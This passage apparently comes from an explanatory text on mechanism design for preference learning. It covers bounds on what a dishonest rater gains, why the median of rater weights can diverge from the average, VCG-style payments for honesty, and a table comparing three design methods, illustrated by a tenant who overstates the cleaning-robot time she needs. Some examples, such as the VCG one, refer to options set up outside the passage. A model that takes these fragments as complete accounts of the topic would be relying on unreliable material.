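What a rater can gain by lying is at most about κ√(d/n), where d is the number of features, n is the number of pairs she compares, and κ measures how well those pairs cover all the models that could result. Four times as many comparisons would halve this limit. If the raters are honest, the average reward falls short of the best possible by at most about

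√(d/k) + k√(d/n)

leaving out constants, logarithms and another factor for coverage. The second term comes from estimating the weights, and more comparisons reduce it. The first is the cost of using the median instead of the average, and only more raters can reduce it.

Adding more raters may not help if their tastes are lopsided, because the proof relies on the median approaching the average as the number of raters grows. Suppose two-thirds of raters give a feature a weight of 0.1 and the others give it −1. The median is 0.1 however many raters there are, so the algorithm raises the feature. But the average weight is about −0.27, so the raters as a group would be better off if the algorithm lowered it.

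Other researchers use payments to encourage raters to be honest, often through versions of the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, which charges each person the value that others lose because she participates. Without rater 1, the method would have picked A, which is worth 1/2 to rater 2, so rater 1 pays 1/2 if her labels lead it to pick B. Lying then leaves her with 3/4 − 1/2 = 1/4, less than the 1/2 she gets by being honest and paying nothing. Kleine Buening and colleagues think such payments are often impractical.

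### What the designer must know about people

The three methods need different information about the people they deal with.

| Method | What the designer must know | What she can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Work backwards from an equilibrium | the game people think they are playing, and that they play it well | the sizes of their payoffs |
| Publish a rule that allows for the response | what people gain and pay by responding, and that they know the rule | how any particular person would have behaved without the rule |
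| Make honesty the best reply | the general form of their preferences, such as having one ideal and disliking distance from it | what they want, and what they expect of each other |

The building could use any of the three methods with the tenant who always wants the cleaning robot for three minutes longer than her flat needs. To infer what the flat needs from her vague requests, it has to know both that she wants three extra minutes and which of several equilibria she is playing. If it commits to granting whatever she asks for, it only has to know that she won't exaggerate by much.

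To make her honest, it could charge for the robot's time. If her flat needs θ minutes and she gets x, her loss is (x − θ − 3)². With a charge of 6 per minute, measured in the same units as her loss, she asks for the x that minimises

(x − θ − 3)² + 6x

which is exactly θ. The building can then believe every request without knowing anything about the state of her flat. But the right charge depends on how much extra she wants. If she really wants five extra minutes, she will still ask for two more than she needs.
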